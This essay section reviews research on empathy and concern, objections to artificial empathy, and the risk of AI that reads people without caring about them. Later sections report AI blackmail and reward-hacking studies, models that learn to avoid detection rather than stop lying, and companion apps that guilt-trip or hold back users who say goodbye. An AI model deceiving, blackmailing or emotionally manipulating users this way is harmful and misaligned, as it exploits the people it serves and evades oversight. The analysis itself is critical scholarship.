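### Batson's helping experiments

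Comparing psychopathy with autism doesn't show whether concern depends on sharing another person's feelings. Psychopathy researchers often count empathic concern as affective empathy, as Burghart and Mier do, so a low affective empathy score may mean that someone doesn't share feelings, doesn't care, or both. Batson's experiments on helping are more useful here because they separate concern from distress.

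In a 1981 experiment, Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine receive what they believed were electric shocks. Elaine was acting, and the students were watching a recording. She appeared to be in pain, and she explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

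Batson's team varied how easy it was to escape. Some participants had to watch only two of the ten rounds of shocks, so they could refuse and leave. The others would have to watch all ten if they refused. The researchers also told some participants that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, expecting this to increase concern, and told others that she was very different.

| What participants believed about Elaine | Offered to help when they could leave | Offered to help when they had to keep watching |
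|---|---|---|
| She was unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| She was like them | 91% | 82% |

People who only want to end their own discomfort should help when they have to keep watching and leave when they can. Most of the women who thought Elaine was unlike them did this. Those who thought she was like them usually helped even when they could leave, as one would expect if they were concerned about Elaine herself.

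Similarity might have affected more than concern, so the researchers ran another experiment that changed how participants interpreted their own feelings. They gave everyone a placebo, telling some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive and others that it would make them uneasy. Participants who attributed their warmth to the pill interpreted their remaining feelings about Elaine as mostly distress, while those who attributed their unease to the pill interpreted theirs as mostly concern. When they could easily leave, 33% of the distress group and 83% of the concern group offered to help.

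Each of these percentages comes from only 11 or 12 people, but Batson's team found similar results in many later experiments. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* (van Dongen, 2020) describes the evidence for Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis as ample. According to this hypothesis, empathic concern produces a desire to help the other person for her own sake.

Critics have looked for a selfish motive that could produce the same results. For example, people might help Elaine to avoid feeling guilty later. Batson therefore gave participants good excuses for not helping, and those who felt concern still tended to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) suggested instead that people help those they feel at one with, so that in helping them they are partly helping themselves. In their studies, this feeling of oneness predicted willingness to help, and concern added little to the prediction.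 But Cialdini's team mostly asked participants what they would do in imaginary situations, and Batson's team did not find the same result in their own tests.

This dispute is about whether concern is ultimately unselfish. Even if Cialdini is right, people who report concern are more likely than people who report distress to help when they could leave instead. The experiments also suggest that concern need not copy the other person's feeling. Batson measured concern with words such as "sympathetic", "tender" and "warm", which don't describe how someone feels while being shocked. However, the participants could also have shared some of Elaine's fear, and the experiments don't show that they would have cared without sharing it.

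### How much understanding does concern need?

The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses Batson's results to work out what has to happen in someone's mind for them to care. He first rules out emotional contagion. If people were only reacting to Elaine's cries, they could end their own distress by leaving. People who help when they could leave must expect her suffering to continue after they go, so they must represent the suffering as hers.

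Nichols also argues that concern doesn't require much skill at imagining other points of view. Children start comforting people in their second year, long before they can pass a false-belief task. Autistic children who fail such tasks can still be troubled by another person's distress. On his account, people have a mechanism by which the simple thought "she is in distress" produces a feeling that moves them to help. He leaves open whether that feeling resembles the other person's distress or is a separate emotion of concern.

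Toddlers may understand more than Nichols assumes. If infants already attribute false beliefs, early comforting might depend on more sophisticated mindreading than the simple thought he describes. This objection has weakened as other laboratories have failed to reproduce the infant studies.

Simple concern can also lead to unhelpful behaviour. The psychologist Martin Hoffman described a toddler who fetched his own mother to comfort a crying friend, although the friend's mother was there too. The toddler seems to have wanted to help but assumed his friend would want what he would. The example is consistent with Nichols's account of the motive, but it shows that concern can't replace knowledge of the other person.

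On Nichols's account, the thought that someone is in distress is enough to produce concern only in a person with a working concern mechanism. The seller thinks "she is in distress" without feeling concern, and most of the evidence suggests that people with psychopathy can do the same.

### Bloom's case for compassion

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people would treat one another better if they relied less on sharing each other's feelings, which this report calls affective empathy. His alternative, which he calls rational compassion, is to care about people and then reason about how best to help them. He regards cognitive empathy as a useful tool, but one that bullies and con artists can use too.

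He gives the example of a child frightened by a barking dog. A parent can pick her up and comfort her without being afraid of the dog, and would probably comfort her less well if they were afraid.

Bloom's main complaint is that shared feeling works like a spotlight, picking out one person at a time, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to oneself, regardless of how many others need help. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) found that people gave more towards treatment for one identified sick child than for a group of eight. In another experiment that Bloom uses, Batson and colleagues (1995) told participants about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. Nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined how she felt chose to move her ahead of children who needed treatment more or had waited longer, compared with about a third of those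 who had tried to stay objective.

He also cites research by Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues, who trained women first to share the suffering of people they saw on film and then to feel compassion for them. The first training made the women feel worse. After the compassion training, they had more positive feelings, and their negative feelings returned to their starting level. This suggests that compassion is easier to sustain than shared suffering, which would matter to a nurse or an aid worker. But the women learned to share suffering first, so the study can't show that the compassion training would have worked alone.

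The experiment with Sheri raises a different problem for Bloom. Batson designed it to produce empathic concern, and he interpreted the result as favouritism caused by caring about her. If he is right, compassion can also lead us to favour one person over others. Bloom can answer that this is why he wants compassion to be rational, but then reason is what makes it fair, and reason might make shared feeling fair too.

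Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) question whether such biases are built into emotion. In one of their experiments, people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one when they expected to have to donate money, but not when they didn't. People may dampen their feelings when they expect caring to demand a lot of them. The psychologist Jamil Zaki similarly argues that people have some choice about when to empathise and can learn to do it more widely, in which case narrow empathy is a habit they could change.

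Bloom's example of the frightened child shows that an adult can care about a child without sharing the child's fear at the time, but not that someone who had never shared anyone's feelings would come to care about people. Blair's theory suggests that such a person might not, because children learn to avoid hurting others partly by being upset when others are. This is hard to test by studying psychopathy, because people with psychopathic traits usually report both sharing others' feelings less and caring about others less, and the questionnaires often don't measure the two separately.

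## The objection that empathy without feeling is incomplete

A language model can work out that someone is sad and write a kind reply, but no test so far shows that it feels anything. Critics argue that such a reply lacks something essential. Some mean that it isn't empathy, others that it helps people less than human empathy does, and others that giving it to someone who is suffering wrongs them. Any of these claims could be true without the others. A chatbot might help people without empathising with them, as a good novel can. It might also comfort a patient and still wrong her, for instance by claiming to be a nurse.

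### From detached doctors to machines

The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern made a similar objection to teaching doctors "detached concern", which means understanding patients' emotions while keeping their own out of it. Medical writers recommended this for much of the twentieth century. *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* finds the idea as early as 1906, when the physician William Osler held that doctors had to neutralise their emotions to see into a patient's inner life. On this view, a doctor who knows *that* a patient is frightened knows enough about how the patient feels.

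In *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001), Halpern argued that doctors also need to imagine how the situation feels to this patient, and that their own emotional response guides them in doing so. She later recommended "engaged curiosity", which *Empathy in patient care* describes as an emotionally involved interest in the patient's point of view. According to *Your pain is not mine*, clinical empathy has slowly replaced detached concern as medicine's core value over the past 20 years. But the Swedish medical students in *Between scientific capital and emotional capital* preferred a cognitive approach to an affective one, and one called switching off empathy a coping strategy that doctors learn.

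A machine that only infers and responds is at least as detached as Osler's doctor. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather's *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) argues that empathic AI in medicine is impossible, immoral or both. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy and don't object to using it for diagnosis.

Montemayor and colleagues argue that emotional resonance helps doctors notice what matters in a patient's story. Suppose a patient says, with a lot of anxiety, that her headache just kept coming back. A doctor who resonates with her anxiety realises that this part of the story matters. If the patient senses this, she says more. Otherwise she keeps back details that can change the diagnosis, such as whether her exhaustion led to depression or the depression came first, which may need different treatment. Doctors can't resonate at will, but they can choose to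 pay attention and try to imagine the patient's situation. Doing so often leads them to resonate, which helps them imagine it better. Montemayor and colleagues think a machine can't do this because resonance is biological. In their view, it can at best apply general rules to the data about a patient.

They describe two other benefits of clinical empathy. Patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations, but those who trust their doctor follow more of them. A major predictor of that trust is whether patients think the doctor is genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who sense that their doctor empathises also cope better with the diagnosis and seek treatment more actively.

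All of this evidence concerns what patients perceive, so it doesn't show that the doctor's feeling produces the benefit. In the cancer consultations described earlier, clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same clinician's empathy barely correlated. The studies also compare human doctors with one another, so they can't show how a machine would do.

Montemayor and colleagues could reply that resonance is how doctors notice the hint. That may be true of doctors, but feelings can also distract people. The listener at Batson's lunch grew uneasy about their own job, and a doctor who dreads a subject may steer the conversation away from it. Fabes and colleagues point out that people's own states routinely make them less accurate, and suggest that an AI companion's replies are unusually well calibrated partly because it feels nothing. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in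 Mental Health Care* reviews 101 articles, 29 of which raised empathy or the lack of a human presence. It reports that AI may lack a good clinician's ability to detect something hard to define, but that not every clinician has this ability and AI could make care more consistent.

Researchers could test this by having actors playing patients give the same hints to doctors and to language models, while independent raters count how often each follows them up. Scripted systems would probably do badly. *Relationally competent attitudes and actions*, a review of research on general practice, reports that a reply prepared in advance can be adequate in theory but wrong for the particular patient. A language model doesn't prepare its replies in advance, but one that receives only text would be at a disadvantage because it can't hear the anxiety in the patient's voice.

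Montemayor and colleagues also consider a system that gets the same results as an empathic doctor by other means, which they call "empathy\*". They reply that it would help patients only by accident, because no intention to help directs its attention. "Accident" seems too strong. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it doesn't go off in a fire by luck. Their case is better against a model trained to win users' approval, since it may be luck if its replies also help a patient. But developers could fix that by training the model differently, so the problem isn't an obstacle in principle.

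Montemayor and colleagues say that a person giving empathy needs no particular conscious feeling, only attention that follows the patient's emotional shifts and a motive to help. They conclude that even a conscious machine would fail if it lacked that motive, so their argument doesn't depend on machines lacking consciousness. The objection therefore concerns caring as much as feeling, and it is only as strong as their claim that no machine could have the right kind of motive.

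### Whether the definition should include feeling

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in The Conversation, argues more directly that machines can't empathise. She sets three conditions for genuine empathy. *Congruence* requires the empathiser to feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion in that situation. *Asymmetry* requires that the empathiser has the emotion only because the other person has it, and that it suits the other person's situation better than the empathiser's own. *Other-awareness* requires at least a rudimentary awareness that the feeling is about someone else.

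Parents who are both delighted by their child's progress don't meet the asymmetry condition, because each has their own reason to be happy. A child who starts crying because another child is crying lacks other-awareness. Misselhorn argues that artificial systems don't meet the congruence condition, because they don't know what it is like to feel anything. The questions of asymmetry and other-awareness then don't arise.

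If the premise about machines is true, the conclusion follows from Misselhorn's definition. But the definition also excludes people whom most of us would call empathetic. The listener who is sorry for the friend isn't frightened with her, and the parent comforting a child isn't afraid of the dog. Both seem to provide what the friend and the child need, so a response can fail to meet the definition without lacking anything essential. These examples don't show that a machine can be empathetic, though, because the listener and the parent feel concern and a machine may not.

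Montemayor and colleagues offer another reason for excluding inference, which they take from Wittgenstein. People don't discover that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. They therefore don't understand others, the argument goes, by matching other people's behaviour to their own and inferring the same inner state. Montemayor and colleagues think a machine could understand others only by that kind of matching. Their argument is a reasonable objection to Mill's argument from analogy, but the theory-theory doesn't start from one's own case. A language model also doesn't have to inspect its own states to learn from text how situations, feelings and words go together.

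A machine could more plausibly meet the usual health-care definition of empathy, which requires understanding and communication but not shared feeling. However, Howcroft and colleagues also cite an analysis of clinical definitions that adds some emotional response, such as concern. A system that feels nothing would not meet that requirement.

Ordinary usage seems closer to Misselhorn's. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all the participants regarded AI empathy as a simulation, and most thought it lacked resonance and caring. One said that people can relate what you are going through to their own lives, but that a chatbot understands it only "on a theoretical level". More interviews and surveys could establish what people mean by "empathy", which matters for advertising and the wording of consent forms, but they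 couldn't establish whether a patient needs everything the word implies.

Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, suggest that developers ask which abilities each use requires instead of looking for the true definition of empathy. They compare three medical uses. A system that answers health questions online has to phrase its answers so that patients understand them, follow the advice and feel able to ask again. An assistant for elderly or disabled people also has to adapt to each user's needs and vulnerabilities. Neither task obviously requires the system to feel anything. The third use is a care provider, for example in mental health therapy, where the developers want patients to feel truly cared for without being misled, which is hard to achieve if the system doesn't care about them.

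This is a sensible way to design a system, but the name still matters. Montemayor and colleagues would allow a program that gives competent adults feedback on their emotions, a sort of smart journal, as long as nobody calls it empathy. They worry that health services under financial pressure will use the word to justify paying for fewer hours of human care, even if patients know they are talking to a machine.

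### Shared feeling and effort

The psychologist Anat Perry puts more weight on what empathy means to the person who receives it. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) argues that people value empathy partly because the other person shares their pain or joy. A machine that writes "I feel your pain" shares neither, so people who know they are talking to a machine can't take the sentence as they would from a friend.

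The other reason is that people give something up to empathise. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, sets out this argument in more detail. Empathising takes time, thought and emotional effort. People have a limited supply of these and often avoid giving them, especially to strangers. If the listener misses a meeting to stay with the friend, she learns that she matters to them. A chatbot gives up nothing to reply and would be just as warm to anyone else, so its warmth doesn't show her that she matters.

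Some people's choices fit this account. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You* describes one of Perry's experiments, in which 40% of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. Desmond Ong, in the Association for Psychological Science article, adds that empathy builds relationships, so people can turn next year to someone who listens to them today.

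One reply is that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A child may not appreciate a parent's empathy, and a man who distrusts psychologists may refuse therapy that would help him, but neither attitude makes the help worthless. Attitudes can also change. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some people that a chatbot had caring motives and others that it had manipulative motives or none. Those who expected it to care found it more empathetic. But telling people that a machine cares doesn't make it care, and Perry's point concerns what the machine actually gives up.

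Critics of the argument that effort makes empathy valuable also cite a study by Yossi Hasson and colleagues (2022), in which people taught that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. The critics argue that the people hugged would hardly value the hug less if they knew what the hugger believed about empathy. That is probably right, but a hug takes time and some courage whatever the hugger believes. A better objection is that effort may be valuable mainly as evidence of care. A parent who comforts a child easily doesn't care less than one who finds it exhausting. If the parent's care is already obvious, the child doesn't need the effort to prove it, but a chatbot's user has no such independent evidence.

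Developers could try to give an artificial companion partiality by designing it to prioritize one user over everyone else. But a company could sell the same companion to a million people, and each copy would prioritize its own user.

Inzlicht, Bloom and colleagues judge empathy by its effect on the recipient, so they consider it an advantage that an artificial system can respond without strain. People tire of empathizing, favour their own groups, and can treat others unfairly for the sake of someone they feel for, as Batson's participants did with Sheri Summers. When Inzlicht and his colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts inspired by classic experiments on empathy, it didn't avoid strangers, tire or favour particular groups, and it cited fairness when declining to put one person first. These were informal tests of a single product, and a system can give fair answers to test questions without treating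 everyone fairly in use. Still, a patient who needs to talk at three in the morning may reasonably care more about getting an answer than about whether giving it was a strain.

They concede that impartial empathy may leave people feeling less special, and call this an open question. They also worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will be disappointed by the limited sympathy their friends can give. Another worry is that people will leave comforting others to machines and get worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may lose their sense of direction.

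How much the lack of feeling matters probably depends on what someone wants. Rubin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a patient's desire for practical tools from the desire for human connection. Research on crisis helplines, for example, finds that people call mainly to have someone to talk to. A patient can want both tools and connection, and may be wrong about which matters more. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to do well at teaching coping skills and badly at making people feel that someone cares.

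Rubin and colleagues describe their proposal as mostly theoretical, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In one study of internet-based therapy with some support from a therapist, patients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they continued treatment. Another study found that users rated their alliance with a therapy chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

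*Why care resists coding* (Wagner, 2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned patients to scenarios with a doctor, AI supervised by a doctor, or AI alone. Patients in the AI-only group reported less trust, satisfaction and willingness to seek such care again. Trust matters for Halpern's argument about following medical advice, but a reaction to a scenario may not last once someone has used a system for a month.

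To find out whether AI empathy works less well than human empathy, researchers would need to assign real patients to human support, AI support or both, tell them honestly which they are getting, and follow them for months. They would need to measure whether patients feel understood, what they disclose, whether they follow advice and how they are doing. If the AI group did as well on all of these, it would be hard to maintain that feeling is necessary for the benefits. If it did worse, researchers would still have to find out whether the cause was the missing feeling or something else a human provides, such as a familiar face.

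### Comfort from a false belief

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck imagined a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people and take them out into the sun. Best of all, it would listen to the same stories again and again. "And it means it," they wrote. *Robots Like Me*, whose author remembers being appalled by this passage, discusses it as an early vision of machines replacing human care. Language models can now reply sensibly to a story, but nobody has shown that they mean it.

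Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024) titled their letter *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* One argument that it does matter is based on an analogy with the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do these things and not just have the experience of doing them. Similarly, someone may want to be cared for and not just to feel cared for. If her comfort rests on a false belief that someone cares, she is missing something she values, even if she never finds out.

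The comparison works only if users have the false belief, and most of those in the 2026 interviews did not. People can also draw comfort from something they know isn't real. Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots to fictional television characters, whom viewers can care about without thinking they exist. Unlike someone in Nozick's tank, these viewers can also turn off the television and phone a friend.

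A belief that people deny in an interview may still influence them. Misselhorn points out that people react to humanlike machines as if the machines had feelings, even when they know that they don't. Researchers could test how much such beliefs matter by asking regular users what they believe after months of conversation, and by checking whether users still feel comforted after being reminded that nobody is there. In the label experiments, knowing that a reply came from AI reduced its effect but didn't remove it, which suggests that only part of the comfort depends on the belief.

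The comparison is strongest for people who can't keep the facts in mind. Montemayor and colleagues discuss people with mild to moderate dementia, who may believe a machine's empathy is real and feel better for it. They think the deception is disrespectful enough to justify looking for alternatives. For loneliness, one of them has recommended supervised visits from real pets instead of robotic ones, or using AI to put people in touch with each other. These are good options where they are available. If the patient would otherwise be alone, a family might reasonably decide that the false belief does less harm, though they would still be choosing to deceive the patient.

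The two sides mostly agree about deception. Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without telling people that it is AI, and they think no technology should rely on its users' naivety.

### Whether a machine can show respect

Misselhorn's further objection applies even if every user knows the truth about the machine and feels better for using it. She argues that people who are suffering have a moral claim to acknowledgment from someone who can really understand them. Giving them a machine instead assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody is listening, and so treats them as objects. She adds that a technical fix for loneliness distracts from its social causes.

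*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* makes a related argument about patients, who justifiably expect that they and their clinician will recognise each other as persons. This recognition has to be voluntary, conscious and mutual, and chatbots meet none of these conditions. The paper illustrates the first condition with a person being dangled off a skyscraper, whose kind words hardly count as recognition because they have so little choice. A chatbot's kind words count even less, the paper argues, because it has no choice at all. Doctors have to be polite as part of their job, but they can still decide how much attention to give a patient, and patients notice the difference.

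These arguments are most convincing when an institution takes a person away. A hospital that replaces the nurse who sits with dying patients with a machine has decided that nobody needs to be there. But someone who opens a chatbot at night because she doesn't want to wake her sister hasn't been treated as an object by anyone. Some people prefer a machine for certain subjects. Two participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, thought they might face less judgement from an AI than from a human doctor. Respecting these people seems to include letting them choose a machine, provided they can also choose a human.

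If everyone who suffers has a claim to another person's shared feeling, then a tired but conscientious doctor who feels nothing at the end of a shift wrongs her patients too. Wagner avoids this conclusion by focusing on responsibility. In his example, an automated system messages a patient who has gone home from hospital. It asks about pain and fever, reassures her, and alerts staff if an answer crosses a threshold. It may catch warning signs, but if it misreads an ambiguous answer or misses something she leaves out, it can't be held responsible for the mistake as the tired doctor can.

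Hospitals can act on this version of the objection. Wagner accepts that AI may be defensible and valuable if a human clinician remains answerable for how the patient's needs are interpreted, though he warns that shared arrangements can leave nobody clearly in charge. An inspector could check whether patients know who is responsible for them, whether they can reach that person, and what happens after a complaint. Surveys could show whether patients feel dismissed. Neither inspections nor surveys would prove that people have a moral claim to another person's attention, since how patients feel can differ from how an institution treats them.

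## The objection that empathy without concern is dangerous

The automated hospital messages in Wagner's example could harm a patient by misreading her, but a system that reads people well could also be dangerous. The seller of career coaching understood the customer and used this to frighten her into buying. Some critics of artificial empathy worry that developers are building machines with the seller's skill and no more concern for people.

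Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) made this charge in the journal *Science Robotics*. They argue that current work concentrates on the cognitive and performative parts of empathy, which means getting machines to read people and to act sympathetic. Because this work overlooks affect, they say, it promotes sociopathic behaviour. ("Sociopathic" here means roughly the same as "psychopathic".)

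Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, explains the reasoning, drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the psychologist Jonas Kaplan, who co-wrote the paper. Human sociopaths also learn by reasoning how to react to other people's emotions, and this hardly stops them from doing harm. A machine that shows sympathy may still do harm too. Kaplan adds that nobody can write a rule for every decision a flexible system will face. A model that can do useful things its developers didn't anticipate can also do harmful ones.

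Most people have some concern for others that can guide them in unforeseen situations. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that current artificial systems have no such motive of their own, and that this limits how far anyone can trust them in unfamiliar circumstances. They propose making machines vulnerable so that the machines have something at stake.

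The argument gives good reason to doubt that reading people and sounding kind make a system safe, but it doesn't establish that only feeling could do so. A hospital's infusion pump has no concern for patients, and its makers keep it safe by limiting what it can do. Setting such limits gets harder as systems do more. Crable imagines a scheduling program that starts putting patients with better-paying insurance ahead of sicker ones. A hospital could easily foresee that and forbid it in advance, but it couldn't forbid something nobody had thought of.

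### How far the comparison with psychopaths holds

Misselhorn, writing in The Conversation, also compares artificial systems to psychopaths, since both can recognise emotions from outward signs, imitate empathy and use these abilities to manipulate people. The important difference, she adds, is that psychopaths choose their own purposes, while a machine's purposes come from its designers, who may want it to keep drivers calm, make employees work harder, sell a product or win votes for a candidate. The information systems researcher Raffaele Ciriello draws the same comparison in Cosmos' *Emotional AI psychopaths and digisexuality*, where he accuses chatbots such as Replika of encouraging users to believe the chatbots are conscious.

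Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines the comparison more closely and finds two shared properties: a lack of moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to an end. The comparison fits people with psychopathic traits only if they are callous and manipulative but controlled enough to plan. It fits AI agents that pursue whatever goal they are given, such as one that blackmails its opponent when told to win at chess.

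It fits less well on motive. The seller wants the customer's money for himself. A chatbot has no use for money, so someone has to give it a reason to take the customer's. Crable points out that AI feels no pain and doesn't fear death, and thinks this makes it worse than a human sociopath, who at least worries about the consequences for himself. But people also cheat and threaten others because they want to be rich or are afraid of being caught. A system without such interests lacks one of the usual restraints on doing harm, but also many of the usual reasons for doing it.

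People with psychopathy and language models also differ in emotion. Clinical evidence shows that people with psychopathy have blunted feelings for others, but they have plenty of wishes of their own. A language model may have no feelings at all. Nerantzi describes Elliot, a patient of Damasio's who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobe. He agonised over trivial decisions, such as choosing a doctor's appointment, and took irrational risks. Damasio thought that without feeling, Elliot could no longer give different options different values. Elliot is a single patient with brain damage, but his case suggests that a lack of feeling isn't enough to make someone a cold schemer, who also needs goals that matter to him.

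Developers can give a language model goals, and they usually train it to be helpful. A critic might compare such a model to a con artist, who helps people only as long as doing so serves another aim. To support the comparison, the critic would need evidence that the model's helpfulness also serves another aim.

Asking the model won't provide that evidence. In a study that Nerantzi cites, researchers asked people with psychopathy why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry. Some answered that it isn't socially acceptable, treating cruelty as a breach of etiquette. A language model would probably give a much better answer, because its training data includes many good ones, but this would show only that it has learned what people say about cruelty.

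A model's behavior is more informative, and Crable reports some worrying examples. The psychologist Roshni Lulla found that released models readily adopted psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian personas when she prompted them to, and often became darker than she had asked. When she prompted them to be very kind, they became only neutral. Another model made racist remarks and talked about killing humans after someone told it that the capital of Germany is Paris.

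These brief descriptions in a university article don't include the numbers needed to judge how common the behaviour is. They also point to a different problem from psychopathy, which is a fairly stable personality. A model that can be considerate in one conversation and vicious in the next has an unreliable character. A user can't protect herself by learning what the model is like, because it may behave differently when its instructions change.

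### Byrnes's argument about more powerful systems

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a system could acquire ruthless aims without anyone intending it. His paper *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In it, he argues with a fictional optimist who finds his prediction bizarre.

Byrnes starts from what such a system could do, like building up companies over several years or inventing new fields of science. It couldn't succeed by acting at random, so it must have some way of finding actions that work. He thinks only two ways are effective in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about, not the moral theory. The other is imitation, which means predicting what a skilled person would do and doing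 the same.

Byrnes argues that a system that searches for ways to reach an outcome is ruthless by default, because it uses any means that work. If its goal is for a person to be happy, it may drug her by force. A system penalized for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

The rule for choosing a reply to Batson's friend has this structure, because it picks the reply with the highest expected value. It seemed harmless because the listener was considering only a few decent replies. Suppose the value of a reply is how happy she looks at the end of lunch, and the search covers every possible reply. Falsely telling her that the firm has decided to let her keep her job would probably win. Most listeners would never consider this, and a system that did would need a reason to reject it. Reading her feelings more accurately wouldn't provide that reason, because it would only help the system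 choose the most convincing lie.

Byrnes accepts that a mind can pursue outcomes without being ruthless, as people can because evolution gave them social instincts. But he claims that nobody yet knows how to give AI anything equivalent, and that the obvious approaches won't work. He doesn't object to ruthless search in a system that plays chess or designs computer chips.

The optimist's best evidence is the conduct of current models. The only minds anyone has observed are those of people and, if they count as minds, language models, and almost none of them are ruthless. Many people use these models every day and get patient, considerate help. Sofroniew and colleagues did study cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail or exploited flaws in how a task was scored, but an entirely ruthless system would behave very differently from the assistants most people know.

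Byrnes agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless by default. He says this is because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless either. He argues that if language models continue to rely on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have already written, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that searches for outcomes. If developers instead find a way to take language models that far, he thinks it will be by adding the same kind of search. Either way, he expects the kindness that comes from imitation to be lost.

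One reader of the post objected that developers already train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, and that this might produce a system that pursues outcomes but keeps human-like goals. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking what they would need in order to invent new sciences, as people have. They would have to keep learning, and they would need a method for choosing which new ideas to keep. He thinks the method could work only if it selected ideas by their results. Over the centuries, such selection would dilute whatever the models had originally learned from human writing.

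The reply explains how kindness could fade but doesn't show that it must. People have also spent thousands of years keeping ideas that worked, and many still care about one another. Byrnes would credit their social instincts, which each generation inherits no matter how much it learns. The disagreement is therefore about whether kindness learned by imitation can also last, perhaps because developers keep training for it or because a considerate system avoids lessons that would make it less considerate.

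The behavior of current models can't settle this, because it is much as Byrnes predicts. Researchers could still test part of his argument by giving copies of one model increasing amounts of training on outcomes, then measuring how often each copy deceives or harms people when that would help it succeed. Byrnes should expect this to happen more often as training continues, even in situations the training didn't cover. If it didn't, his argument would be weaker, though he could say that the training hadn't gone far enough.

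His argument also only partly supports Christov-Moore and colleagues. Both hold that a system can understand people perfectly and still treat them badly. But Byrnes attributes the danger to how a system chooses its actions, so adding feeling would help only if it changed what the system searched for.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps already show how a business can use a machine's apparent feelings. Character.ai, Replika and similar products offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra features, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave.

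Many users say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, rising to over half in some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, while the app can still reply.

The researchers tested six apps with 200 conversations each. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative. In some manipulative replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that it would suffer, or described itself physically holding the user back.

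Five of the apps did this in 37.4% of their replies on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Flourish also runs on a language model, but it belongs to a public benefit corporation and had no advertising or paid extras at the time. Flourish is only one app, but the contrast suggests that such behaviour depends on what a company wants from its product rather than on the absence of feeling.

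In the next experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, chose a farewell and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| The chatbot needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
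| The user hasn't answered a question | 55 | 1.5 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The most effective one aroused curiosity without making an emotional appeal, while the plea from a chatbot claiming to need the user worked least well. People's ratings of their own feelings suggested that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than guilt or enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, some while reassuring the chatbot.

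To produce these replies, an app has to recognise a goodbye, but it doesn't need to know whether the user is lonely, bored or late for work. The apps produced them after only four exchanges, and in the experiment everyone in a group got the same sentence. The study is therefore better evidence that apps can do harm by performing feelings than that they can do harm by reading users' feelings accurately. An app that learned which users were lonely, and saved its pleas for them, would be much closer to the seller of career coaching.

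Fabes and colleagues explain that a chatbot's plea to stay is misleading because the model computes each reply afresh from the text it receives, so there is no continuing subject to wait for the user or miss her. Even when a friendly message seems to arrive unprompted, a separate scheduling system has prompted the model to write it. The character's name, history and personality are also editable text, so a company could make a companion clingy or easy-going by changing a few sentences, without altering the model.

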